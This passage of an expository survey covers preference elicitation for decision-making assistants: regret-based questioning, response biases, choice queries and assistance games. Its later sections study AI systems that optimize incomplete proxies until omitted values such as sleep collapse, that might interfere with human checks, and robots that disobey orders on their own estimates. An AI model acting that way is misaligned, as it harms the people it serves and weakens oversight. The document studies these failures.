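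That result also depended on updating the list of policies during the session. Each answer shrinks the feasible reward set, so some policies on the list can no longer be the best. The program dropped these and used the ten seconds before the next answer to find better ones. With a fixed list, it needed almost 35 questions to reach the 20% mark, then stalled at roughly 18%. The researchers generated the reward limits artificially, so the test doesn't show that caregivers could answer 60 such questions reliably.

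The interview for additive utilities also works for a single time step. A local question would compare a mild prompt for certain with a gamble between no prompt and a call to the caregiver. A global question would compare the weight of prompts with the weight of delay. But the confusion between reward and value affects local questions too. A caregiver may rate stronger prompts highly because they work better, although the transition probabilities already account for this. The caregiver has to judge the prompt as if it had no effect on what the person does next.

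Regan's proposal slides outline a type of question that avoids this. The program works out how often each level of an attribute would occur under two policies and asks which set of frequencies the user prefers. For hand-washing, it could ask, "Would you rather have two prompts per wash and no calls, or one call and no prompts?" The frequencies include everything that follows from each policy, so the caregiver doesn't have to separate immediate effects from later ones. In the example, this one answer determines the best policy, which is to prompt until it works if the caregiver prefers two prompts and to call at once otherwise. The slides list these questions as planned work and report no tests of them.

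MDPs also assume additivity over time, because they sum the rewards from each step. This assumption can fail in the same way as in Fishburn's example of dinner on two nights. If each prompt carries a fixed penalty, then ignoring discounting, an even chance of two prompts or none has the same expected reward as one prompt for certain. But someone who finds repeated prompts humiliating will prefer the single prompt. As with hours spent in coach, the remedy is to add the missing feature to the description. COACH's state already records failed prompts, so a designer could add a penalty for prompting again, though there would then be more parameters to elicit.

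### Asking questions while planning

In the COACH test, planning and questioning alternate, but each round considers complete policies. *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems* (Benabbou and Perny, 2017) combines planning and questioning more closely for decision trees, in which decisions alternate with chance events and each path ends in an outcome such as a profit. If the utilities are known, a program can solve a tree by finding the best choice at each of the last decisions and then working back to the first. Several choices at each point may turn out to be best if the utilities are unknown, and the combinations multiply as the program works back.

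Benabbou and Perny's program avoids this by asking standard-gamble questions at each decision until one choice is good enough to keep. It limits the regret at each decision to δ/η, where η is the largest number of decisions on any path, so the losses along a path add up to at most δ. Benabbou and Perny prove that the number of questions grows at most polynomially with the size of the tree.

For a tree with 18 levels, nine decisions on each path and 262,144 end points, the guaranteed bound for δ = 0.1 is about 2.1 million questions, but simulated users answered only 23 on average. The program assumed that utility was a smooth, rising curve described by a small number of weights, so each answer also gave information about other outcomes.

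Asking early takes less computing time but more questions. With 12 levels and the same δ, the program that asked early took 1.2 seconds and about 20 questions. A program that found every policy that could be best before asking any questions took 12 minutes but needed only about nine. Benabbou and Perny describe the utility as additive, but their method elicits one curve over a single kind of outcome, and they leave several attributes as an extension. One advantage over asking about rewards is that the user can't confuse an outcome's own worth with what it leads to, because nothing follows the end of a path.

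*Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* applies a similar idea to MDPs. The designer only has to rank the rewards, and a tutor compares sequences of rewards when the program needs more information.

### Asking or watching

A program can also watch what people do instead of asking them questions. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for reward functions under which the observed behavior would be optimal. If an experienced caregiver always keeps prompting until the person continues, the program can infer that two prompts are no worse than stepping in. Watching gives the same information as the question about frequencies, without interrupting anyone. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* treats behavior as another source of limits on the feasible reward set, so a program could watch first and then ask only about the remaining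 uncertainty that affects its decision.

The inference relies on the assumption that people act optimally. In the example above, it is optimal for the caregiver to prompt once and then take over only if the reward function penalizes a call exactly twice as much as a prompt, which would be a coincidence. More likely, the caregiver thinks a second prompt won't work, dislikes nagging or is in a hurry. These explanations require different changes to the model, and we can't tell from the behavior alone which one is right.

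Even optimal behavior fits many reward functions. For instance, if every reward is zero, every policy is optimal. Behavior also reveals little about situations the person never encounters, whereas a program can ask about any situation. Minimax regret makes the ambiguity less of a problem because the program doesn't have to pick one of the reward functions that fit, but it still needs answers if those functions lead to very different policies.

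In principle, watching handles the confusion between reward and value better than asking does, because the caregiver just acts and the program works out which part of each choice comes from later consequences. But to do this, the program needs to know what the caregiver believes those consequences are. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If Alice likes the taste, an assistant should cook vegetables more often. If Alice chose them only for health, it should look for healthier ice cream. Watching more dinners of the same kind won't show which is true, but the assistant could ask Alice, "Which would you rather eat if both were equally healthy?"

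## Errors in people's answers and tests with real users

Most of the tests described so far used simulated users who never gave a wrong answer. Real people make slips, which vary from one occasion to the next, and have biases, which push their answers in the same direction every time. A program can deal with slips by asking again, but that doesn't work for biases. Psychologists have found biases both in the weights people give to attributes and in their answers to standard gambles.

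### Weights that depend on the list

In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (1988), Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt asked people to weight what they wanted from a job. Every version of the task covered the same three objectives, described with three, four, five or six attributes. When an objective was split into more attributes, its parts together got significantly more weight than the whole had received. The objective hadn't changed, so its total weight should have stayed the same.

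This bias can easily change a recommendation. Suppose the flight assistant skips the gambles and asks the first traveller to rate each attribute's importance in points. The traveller gives class 20, connections 10, duration 20 and delay 50, which match the scaling constants from the full interview. A designer then replaces "class" on the form with "seat" and "meals", and the traveller gives each 20. Business class scores 0.7 on both seat and meals.

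| | Class as one item | Seat and meals listed separately |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the cabin | 20/100 = 0.20 | 40/120 = 0.33 |
| Coach, one connection, 4–6 hours, on time | **0.65** | 0.54 |
| Business, one connection, 6–8 hours, 45 minutes late | 0.60 | **0.62** |

The assistant now books the business ticket, and the traveller loses 0.05 in utility. Giving each part as many points as the whole is an extreme case, but the recommendation changes once seat and meals together get more than about 27 points.

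Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Weber also found in 1993 that people adjusted an attribute's weight much less than they should have when the range of its levels changed. In the earlier example of airlines that are never more than an hour late, the weight of delay should fall from 0.50 to 0.23 and that of class should rise to 0.31. The traveller should then accept a 45-minute delay to move from coach to first class. With the old weights, the assistant would count the delay as a loss of 0.50 and the better cabin as a gain of 0.20, so it would book coach.

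The standard gamble avoids some of this because it states both ends of the range. But it has a bias of its own.

### The pull of certainty

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 95 people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000. Eighty per cent took the sure amount. They also asked them to choose between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. This time 65% chose the 4,000, so the 3,000 was much less popular when it was no longer certain. The second problem is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so someone who maximizes expected utility cannot strictly prefer the 3,000 in one and the 4,000 in the other.

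A standard gamble always puts a certain outcome against a risky one, so this preference for certainty affects every answer. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated the size of the effect from the choices of 25 graduate students. In their model, a person treats a probability p of winning as if it were

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61).

This gives w(0.65) ≈ 0.50. A traveller who values the connecting flight at 0.50 would be indifferent between it and a 65% chance of the best trip, and the assistant would record a utility of 0.65. Bound queries have the same problem. This traveller would keep the flight if offered a 60% chance of the best trip instead, because w(0.60) is only about 0.47. The assistant would then conclude that the flight is worth at least 0.60, which rules out the true value of 0.50.

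The people in the 1979 experiment liked certainty in one problem and took the risk in an equivalent one. A program that maximizes expected utility therefore has to go against one of the two answers, even for a traveller who likes certainty and arguably should get it. The program could also correct the answers with the formula and record 0.50 instead of 0.65, but the exponent of 0.61 was the median among those students, and finding the right exponent for each user would mean eliciting another number. *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, examines the conflict between this model of behavior and regret-based elicitation, and concludes that people's systematic departures from expected utility can undermine the standard process.

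Comparing sure outcomes avoids the problem, but the answers can't show how a traveller feels about a one-in-five chance of missing a meeting.

### Preferences that people form while answering

An answer can be biased only if the person has a true utility that it fails to match. Many psychologists doubt that people have one before they are asked. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with nearly the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. People often chose the safer bet but then demanded a higher price to sell the riskier one. Of 173 students, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet.

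If these were random slips, about as many people would have made the opposite mistake. The usual explanation is that people work out an answer on the spot and rely on whatever the question emphasizes. A question about price draws attention to the $16, while a choice draws attention to the chance of winning. On this view, an interview partly creates the preferences it measures.

Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, accept that users often construct some of their preferences while deciding, and call the idea of a latent utility function a "methodological convenience". They argue that a program still has to find out what those preferences are, however they arose. This is a fair point, since an assistant has to book something, but all the methods so far assume that answering one question doesn't change the utility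 function that the next question measures. If it does, two good sequences of questions could lead the same traveller to different tickets, each with a maximum regret of zero.

Standard questions leave no room for people to explore or construct their preferences, a drawback listed in Boutilier's 2009 lecture slides, *Preference Elicitation with Subjective Features*. Asking people about what they are experiencing can help. In *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems*, Perrault and Boutilier model a program whose questions are easier to answer, and get more reliable answers, when they concern the user's current or recent surroundings. A person in a room at 19°C can say whether it is too cold much more easily than someone imagining that room in July. The program must weigh the user's current comfort against learning more, because it can only ask good questions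 about temperatures that it lets the user experience.

### Forty people looking for a place to rent

Braziunas and Boutilier tested their approach on 40 users and published the results in 2010 as *Assessing Regret-based Preference Elicitation with the UTPREF Recommendation System*. UTPREF helps students find rental accommodation. It keeps a GAI model of the user's preferences and recommends apartments by minimax regret. The researchers tested whether UTPREF found the best or nearly best apartments, whether users understood and accepted minimax regret, and whether carefully specified local questions gave more accurate results than simpler ones.

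Boutilier had summarized his user study with Braziunas, evidently this one, while it was under review. The program found near-optimal apartments and took much less time and effort than searching even a small database. Users found minimax regret understandable and reasonably intuitive, and were very satisfied with the process. They accepted some types of question more readily than others.

Boutilier also concluded that additive models were not realistic, but that the machinery needed to elicit GAI models "soundly" was overkill. The second conclusion is surprising because, in theory, a local question has no definite answer unless it fixes the neighboring attributes. Questions that don't fix them probably still work because people assume ordinary values for whatever is left out. Someone asked about a bigger kitchen probably imagines an apartment at a normal rent. This should work less well for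 the traveller who prefers short flights when they are on time and long ones when they are late, since neither case is the obvious one to imagine.

The study is good evidence that people can use such a program without an expert beside them, but weaker evidence that its recommendations are accurate. Experimenters don't know a participant's true utility function, so they can only check a recommendation against the participant's other judgments, which the program's questions may have influenced. Students looking for an apartment also know roughly what they want, while a patient choosing between unfamiliar treatments may not.

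Ease of use can also conflict with accuracy. Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2008) had 32 participants try several ways of expressing preferences about holidays, and simple ratings of attributes did well. Such ratings are quick to give, but they usually leave each attribute's range unstated.

### Asking people to pick from a list

A *choice query* shows the user a few options and asks which one they like best. A comparison query is a choice query with two options. Shops already show customers lists like this, and a customer may buy something from one, so the same list can be both a question and a recommendation.

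Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, proved that if people answer without error, the best set of k options to recommend is also the best set of k options to ask about when the program looks only one question ahead. The same set can therefore serve both purposes, although a good question should separate travellers with different tastes and a good recommendation should contain something this traveller will like.

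In the three-flight example from the section on expected value, a holidaymaker (probability 0.6) values A, B and C at $300, $120 and $260, while someone with a meeting values them at $100, $280 and $230. The value of a pair as a recommendation is what travellers get on average if each takes the flight they prefer from it. Its value as a question is what they get on average if the program uses their choice to book the best of all three flights.

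| Pair shown | Value as a recommendation | Value as a question |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | **$292** | **$292** |
| A and C | $272 | **$292** |
| B and C | $268 | **$292** |

All three pairs are equally good questions, because each reveals which kind of traveller is choosing. Only the pair A and B is also the best recommendation. C and A have the highest average values on their own, so a website that lists its top two options would show that pair and do $20 worse.

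The proof has three steps:

1. A set is worth at least as much as a question as it is as a recommendation. After hearing the choice, the program can always book the chosen option, and it may know of a better one.
2. Take any set, and replace each option with what the program would book if the user chose that option. For A and C, the program would book A after hearing "A" and B after hearing "C", so the new set is A and B. As a recommendation, the new set is worth at least as much as the old set was as a question, because users can now choose for themselves among the options that the program would have booked.
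3. So no question can be worth more than the best recommendation set. By step 1, that set is worth at least this much as a question too, which makes it the best question.

The same argument applies to minimax regret. The adversary picks a utility function and a rival, and the user then takes the best option in the set. Viappiani and Boutilier give an example with five options that score between 0 and 1 on two features, where the user's weights for the features are unknown. The best single recommendation has a maximum regret of 0.50. The best pair has a maximum regret of 0.07, although its members individually have maximum regrets of 0.65 and 0.75. One is good for users who care mostly about the first feature, and the other for those who care mostly about the second. Asking the user to choose between the two is also an optimal question, since either answer leaves a regret of at most 0.07.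 The current solution strategy would pair the best single option with the rival that causes its maximum regret, which could leave a regret of 0.10.

The theorem still concerns only the next question, but choice queries can make looking one step ahead less harmful. In Boutilier's problem with the circle of outcomes, no bound query about a single outcome had any value. If the program instead asks whether the user would take the safe option or the gamble on outcomes 1 and 2, one user in six picks the gamble and gains 0.20, so the question is worth 0.033, more than the 0.02 deducted for asking it. A myopic program would go through the gambles one by one and find the right one after 3.3 questions on average, a little slower than the best plan but much better than asking nothing.

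Lists of three can also reveal preferences that pairs cannot. MIT News reported in June 2026 on research into this limit of pairwise comparisons. Suppose half the travellers rank three flights A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly, as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. But when travellers see all three flights, nobody picks B, whereas a third of them would if the six rankings were equally common. A company with only pairwise answers from past customers would not know that A and C are the two flights to show.

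### Building the list one option at a time

A shop with 1,000 products has almost 500,000 possible pairs and more than eight trillion possible sets of five. The theorem helps because a recommendation set is easier to optimize than a question. The set's value is *submodular*, meaning that adding an option helps a small set at least as much as it helps a larger set containing it. For example, adding a flight to a list benefits only the travellers who prefer it to every flight already there, and fewer travellers do as the list grows.

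For functions like this, a *greedy* algorithm, which adds whichever option helps most at each step, is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k of the best possible value for a set of k options. That is 75% for two options, about 70% for three, and never less than 63%. With the three flights, it picks C first and then A, for a value of $272, or 93% of the best.

The guarantee is weaker for questions than it sounds because it applies to the total value, not to the improvement over booking immediately. Here it guarantees only $219 (75% of $292), which is less than the $248 the assistant could get without asking anything. Viappiani and Boutilier also propose *query iteration*, which repeats the replacement in step 2 of the proof until the set stops changing. Starting from A and C, it reaches A and B in one step. Query iteration has no guarantee, but in their tests it found near-optimal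 sets much faster than the greedy method.

### What mistakes change

Boutilier's 2002 model gave wrong answers a fixed probability. Viappiani and Boutilier extend this to lists by giving each option other than the favorite the same small chance of being picked by mistake. The theorem still holds, but for the best set of *at most* k options, because adding an option can lower a list's value when people make mistakes, which never happens when answers are perfect. For example, if each wrong option has a 10% chance of being picked, adding C, which is neither kind of traveller's favorite, to a list of A and B lowers its value from $274 to $269.60.

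When people make mistakes, it also becomes more important to offer options that do less harm if picked by accident. If travellers choose wrongly from a pair more than about 19% of the time, A and C becomes the best pair to offer, because C is a tolerable flight for everybody. If they choose wrongly more than about 32% of the time, it is better for the assistant to recommend C alone.

A fixed error rate is unrealistic, since people rarely confuse a wonderful flight with a dreadful one. The *logistic* model makes mistakes depend on the difference in utility. For two options that differ by Δ, the chance of picking the worse one is

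1 / (1 + e^(γΔ)),

where a larger γ means more reliable answers. If γ is 1/20 per dollar, a traveller picks the worse of two flights 27% of the time when they differ by $20, and less than 1% of the time when they differ by $100. Frequent mistakes are therefore cheap and expensive ones are rare. The chance of a mistake times its cost is never more than 0.28/γ for a pair, or about $5.60 here. The best recommendation set may no longer be exactly the best question under this model, but Viappiani and Boutilier prove a limit on how much worse it can be.

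Neither model accounts for how the list of options can influence a choice. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Tversky offered one group of people a choice between two cameras, priced at about $170 and $240, and the group split evenly. A second group could also choose a camera for about $470. In this group, 22% chose the cheapest camera and 57% chose the middle one. In the logistic model, adding an option never changes the ratio of the probabilities of choosing two others, so a program using it would conclude that the second group valued the middle camera more, relative to the cheapest, than the first group did. An assistant that adds C to A and B could make the same mistake, because C is a compromise between them.

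### When one wrong answer is permanent

Viappiani and Boutilier say the main limitation of minimax regret is that it cannot deal naturally with noisy answers. One wrong answer can permanently rule out the user's true utility function. If 3% of answers are wrong, a user who answers 40 questions has about a 30% chance of getting them all right.

In the example of the three tickets priced in dollars, one wrong answer can make the true loss larger than the program's stated maximum. Suppose business class is really worth $190 to the traveller and a non-stop flight $90, so that the budget ticket, which the program recommends at first, is the best. If the traveller says by mistake that they prefer the business ticket to the non-stop one, the program switches to the business ticket, as before, and calculates a maximum loss of $40, although the true loss is $60.

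The program may never detect a user's wrong answers. A contradiction between answers would indicate an error, but the current solution strategy for comparisons only selects questions to which either answer is consistent with the earlier ones. The feasible utility set therefore never becomes empty, however many answers are wrong.

One remedy is to allow for slightly wrong answers. Decision analysts have long done this with UTA, a method that fits additive functions to a person's rankings. UTA gives each comparison a *slack variable*, which measures how far the fitted function violates it, and minimizes the total violation. A regret-based program can instead keep every utility function whose total violation is within some limit. With a limit of $60 for the three tickets, the traveller's answer means only that business class is worth at least $90 more than a non-stop flight, instead of at least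 $150 more. The true values remain in the set, and the program stays with the budget ticket and its guarantee of $60. But it would have done the same if the answer had been correct, so it needs more questions to learn the same amount.

A Bayesian program can recover from a user's wrong answers. In the earlier example, where one answer in ten is wrong, the answer "A" raised the probability of a holiday from 60% to 93%. An equally informative answer against a holiday brings it back to 60%, and a second such answer lowers it to 14%.

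Both remedies work best for errors that vary from question to question, but the traveller who overvalues certainty makes the same error every time. After a hundred questions about gambles involving the connecting flight, a Bayesian program that models only random errors will assign almost all its probability to values near 0.65 for the flight's utility, when the true value is 0.50.

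## Attributes the designer left out, 2009–2021

Every method so far starts from a list of attributes and assumes that nothing important is missing. Suppose the list for flights omits arrival time, and a traveller hates landing at night. The assistant will sometimes book a night arrival, but the harm is limited because it can only choose among scheduled flights. A system that can change its surroundings may do far more harm, because it can push the missing attribute to levels that no seller would have offered.

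Complete lists of attributes are hard to write. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the problem to business contracts, which leave gaps because covering every case is costly or impossible, some terms can't be enforced, and new information arrives later. It concludes that "perfect reward specification is routinely not possible" and that designers should plan for a permanent gap in the specification.

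### An objective that covers only some attributes

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when such a gap harms the person the system serves. In their model, the state of the world has L attributes, and the person always wants more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, such as time, money or attention, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C rises with every attribute. The designer gives the system a *proxy objective* that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L. The system then changes the state step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

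Their example is a program that recommends content online. The designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the attributes' levels, and the sum of the squares of those levels cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

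Suppose the levels start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. If the system shifts resources evenly towards revenue and engagement quality, the two attributes in its proxy, the total rises to 20, when all four levels are 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when those two attributes are each about 7.07 and the other two are zero. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to about 14.1, so it gives the system no sign that the total has started to fall. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects such failures with Goodhart's law, the observation that optimizing a proxy can lead away from the goal it stands for.

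### A holiday without sleep

The loss in that example is modest because squares are never negative. Pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them, so the system stops at zero. The loss can be much larger if reducing the missing attribute further always frees more resources.

Suppose an assistant plans a traveller's holiday. Each day has 16 hours to divide between sightseeing and sleep, and the traveller's utility is

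log₂(hours of sightseeing) + log₂(hours of sleep),

so doubling either adds one point. The designer listed only sightseeing.

| Sightseeing | Sleep | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 12 hours | 2.00 | 5.58 |
| 8 hours | 8 hours | 3.00 | **6.00** |
| 12 hours | 4 hours | 3.58 | 5.58 |
| 14 hours | 2 hours | 3.81 | 4.81 |
| 15 hours | 1 hour | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| 15½ hours | ½ hour | **3.95** | 2.95 |

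The assistant helps at first, because the traveller had been sleeping for 12 hours a day. Once sightseeing reaches eight hours a day, each further change makes the traveller worse off, and beyond 12 hours the traveller would have been better off without the assistant. The traveller's true utility falls without limit as sleep approaches zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this pattern is general. If the process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were higher, the system could still lower it and spend the freed resources on the proxy.

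Their main theorem gives conditions under which the result is arbitrarily bad. It assumes that, for every level of true utility, the set of possible states at least that good is *compact*, which here means roughly that no attribute can rise or fall forever without making the state either impossible or worse than that level. Optimizing any incomplete proxy then eventually takes true utility down to a given level or below, provided that the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough.

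The proof uses the fact that one of the states in the set has the highest proxy value. From that state, the system can still take a little from the omitted attribute and give it to a listed one, which raises the proxy further. The highest proxy values therefore lie outside the set, among states worse than the chosen level. Conversely, if the set isn't compact for some level, there is an incomplete proxy that the system can optimize fully without true utility staying below that level.

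The theorem applies, for example, when utility and resource use are both sums of one term per attribute, each extra unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the utility gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero. An additive utility function therefore gives no protection when the list omits attributes, even if the interview measured every local value function and scaling constant perfectly.

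### What the theorem depends on

Whether the assistant does harm depends on the assumptions in the holiday example. If the hotel guarantees six hours of sleep, the final schedule has ten hours of sightseeing and a utility of 5.91, which is higher than at the start. If every hour of sightseeing or sleep is worth one point, every schedule is worth 16 and the assistant does no harm. If sightseeing required money instead of time, the assistant would have no reason to cut sleep. An assistant that stopped at eight hours of sightseeing would have produced the best possible schedule, even with the wrong objective.

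A referee whose comments appear on NeurIPS's page for *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) thought the results depended heavily on the assumption that everything rises with every attribute. The referee restated the main theorem, in effect, as the claim that optimizing arbitrarily far ruins utility unless there is a way to do so without ruining it. This is a little unkind but mostly right. The theorem is useful as a list of conditions to check in a particular system, but it is not evidence that real systems meet them.

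Another referee objected that the model assumes an AI system that can do almost anything, while real systems had narrow tasks and designers tested their objectives. That description of real systems was fair in 2020 but is less so now. Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, praised the paper for formalizing several important ideas but doubts that AI systems will by default behave like maximizers of a fixed utility function. If he is right, the theorem is more a description of a design to avoid than of a likely future.

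### Remedies that need a person to notice

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is for the system to keep every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is also a gain in true utility. In the holiday example, this keeps sleep at 12 hours and leaves no time for more sightseeing, so the assistant is safe but useless. If the proxy listed more attributes, the assistant could at least rebalance those. The system also has to know what it must not change, which is hard if nobody has listed it. One NeurIPS referee added that constancy can itself be undesirable. If a tree is growing in a garden and its height isn't in the proxy, the system has to keep cutting the tree back.

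The other remedy is for a person to check regularly and either change the proxy or switch the system off. This guarantees nothing if the system can ruin the traveller's sleep for an extra minute of sightseeing, since the person would then have to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is *efficient*, meaning it reduces omitted attributes only as much as improving the proxy requires.

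The person then includes in the proxy the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource. At four hours of sightseeing, another hour adds 0.32 to the traveller's utility, and the lost hour of sleep subtracts only 0.13. Sightseeing is the right proxy until it reaches eight hours, when another hour of either adds the same utility. Every step is an improvement as long as the person checks often enough and the system doesn't interfere with the checks.

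Combining the remedies makes the process converge to the best possible state, provided that the proxy always contains the attributes with the highest and lowest marginal value and the system holds all the others constant.

The same referee pointed out that choosing these proxies requires the true utility function, and that a designer who had it could use it as the objective. In practice, the person needs somewhat less. A tired traveller can say that sleep now matters more than museums without being able to write down a formula, but has to notice the problem in time and connect it with the schedule.

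### What one customer means by "safe"

A decade earlier, Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani (2009) addressed incomplete attribute lists from the customer's side in *Online Feature Elicitation in Interactive Optimization*. Many car buyers want a safe car, but "safe" is not in the catalog, and it can't easily be added because buyers mean different things by it. A parent may be thinking of air bags and child restraints, and a fast driver of brakes and roll bars. The paper treats safety as a *subjective feature*, a yes-or-no property that each user defines differently in terms of catalog attributes. It models a car's utility as the value of its listed attributes plus a bonus if the user considers it safe.

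The program learns the definition with *membership queries*, such as "Do you consider this car safe?" It keeps every definition that fits the answers and recommends a car by minimax regret, with the adversary now choosing the definition. As with utilities, the program needs to learn only the parts of the definition that affect the decision.

Suppose safety is worth $2,000 to a customer, who has already said that the sedan isn't safe. Before safety is counted, the sedan is worth $10,000, the hatchback $9,000 and the van $7,500. The hatchback is worth $1,000 more than the sedan if it is safe and $1,000 less if it isn't, so recommending the wrong one loses $1,000 either way. The program can settle the choice by asking whether the hatchback is safe. It doesn't need to ask about the van, which would be worth only $9,500 even if it were safe.

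The 2009 tests used simulated customers and products with 30 yes-or-no attributes. In a standard learning method, the customer answers questions about random products until one qualifies, then about that product with one attribute changed at a time, to find out which attributes matter. In the current solution strategy, the customer answers questions about the recommended product or its worst rival. When the bonus was 5% of the highest value, this strategy took about five questions to reach a target reduction in regret, and the standard method took nearly 30. With a bonus of 50%, the strategy took about 25 questions and the standard method over 60. If the customer could name one qualifying product at the start, the standard method eliminated regret in ten questions.

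Those tests assumed that the rest of the customer's utility function was known. A year later, Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani, in *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility*, dropped that assumption and added comparison queries. Answers to these are harder to interpret, because a customer who prefers one car to another may like its listed attributes better or may think that only that car is safe. The program allows for both explanations. It also splits the current regret into a part due to unknown utilities and a part due to the unknown definition of "safe", and asks about whichever is larger.

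In simulations with 20 yes-or-no attributes and about 2,100 available products, this approach roughly halved the guaranteed limit on regret in 12 questions. The actual loss was much smaller, about 2% of the initial regret after ten questions, and the program found the best product after about 30 questions on average. With longer definitions, 100 questions reduced the guaranteed limit to about a sixth of its initial value.

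These programs let customers use their own words, but they don't add information to the catalog. Boutilier and colleagues note that, in principle, the program could elicit the same utilities from catalog attributes alone, and they exclude features that can't be defined that way, such as a car's looks. If "safe" depends on a crash record that isn't in the catalog, two cars with identical entries can differ in safety, but every definition available to the program will classify them the same way.

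### Learning which features matter

Later methods make fewer assumptions about the form of the missing feature. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini, 2015) describes a program, CLEO, that considers every logical combination of simple conditions up to a certain size. One combination might be "a garden, unless there is a park nearby". The user compares pairs of options, and the program searches for a utility function that fits the answers with as few combinations as possible. It can handle inconsistent answers, but it still builds every combination from catalog attributes.

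In *Coactive Critiquing* (2016), users improve the program's suggestions and criticize them, and the program adds new features based on the criticisms. It often needed many fewer features than methods given more information to make comparable or better recommendations.

The problem is harder for robots, because their sensors record far more than any list of attributes covers. Suppose a person keeps pushing a robot's arm away from a laptop, but the robot's features don't include distance from the laptop. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the robot detects that its features can't explain the pushes and requests *feature traces*, movements along which the missing feature steadily rises or falls. A neural network learns the feature from these traces. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), participants taught good features this way and found the procedure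 intuitive. But someone still has to recognize what is missing and be able to demonstrate it.

### Assistance games

A robot can also learn what a person wants without stopping to ask. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a person and a robot as two players with the same reward function, which only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions and updates it by watching the person act. Such models are also called *assistance games*. The robot doesn't copy the person's desires, so if it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it makes them coffee but doesn't start wanting coffee itself.

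As in Boutilier's 2002 model, the hidden state includes what the person wants, and the robot bases every decision on its belief about that state. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors prove that the game reduces to a POMDP. The main difference is that Boutilier's user only answers questions, while the person in an assistance game also acts and can choose actions to show the robot what they want.

In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to a person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind.

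Suppose θ is 0.49. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that the person prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each item instead, the two are worth only 1.00, but a robot that interprets this choice correctly makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

With the best pair of strategies, the person makes one of each item when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. At the lower limit, 51 of each item are worth exactly as much as the 92 staples the two would otherwise make. Standard inverse reinforcement learning would misread this person's hint because it assumes that people act as if nobody were watching.

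Solving such games takes a lot of computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced it by an exponential factor and allowed for people who don't act rationally. But the best strategies assume that the person and the robot agreed beforehand on what the person's actions mean, which Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors admit is unrealistic. For example, somebody who makes one paperclip and one staple may just want one of each, and not be signalling anything to the robot.

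### When no hypothesis is right

Every assistance game starts with a set of possible reward functions. A robot that is unsure which one is right has a reason to watch, ask and accept correction. This uncertainty is a good safeguard against wrong weights, but it may do nothing about a missing attribute.

Suppose the holiday assistant knows that the traveller puts a positive weight on sightseeing, but not how large that weight is. More sightseeing is then better under every hypothesis, so every question has an expected value of zero and the 16-hour schedule has a maximum regret of zero. Although the assistant is uncertain about the objective, it behaves exactly as it would if it were certain.

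Adding a hypothesis, with a probability of 10%, that sleep matters as much as sightseeing improves the schedule only slightly if the assistant can't ask about it. The assistant then maximizes average utility by scheduling 14 hours 33 minutes of sightseeing and 1 hour 27 minutes of sleep. But asking whether sleep matters is now worth 0.28 points, if a point counts the same under both hypotheses. One unlikely hypothesis is therefore enough to make the assistant ask, provided that someone included sleep in the first place.

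A missing attribute can also make a robot less likely to follow orders. Suppose a traveller orders a flight because a friend is on it, although another flight is faster, cheaper and more comfortable. No positive weights on speed, price and comfort make the ordered flight the better one, so an assistant that acts on its own estimate of the traveller's preferences will treat the order as a mistake and book the other flight. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) reports simulations in which robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than robots that simply followed orders. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. Robots with them were more obedient and still ended up making better choices than the person's orders.

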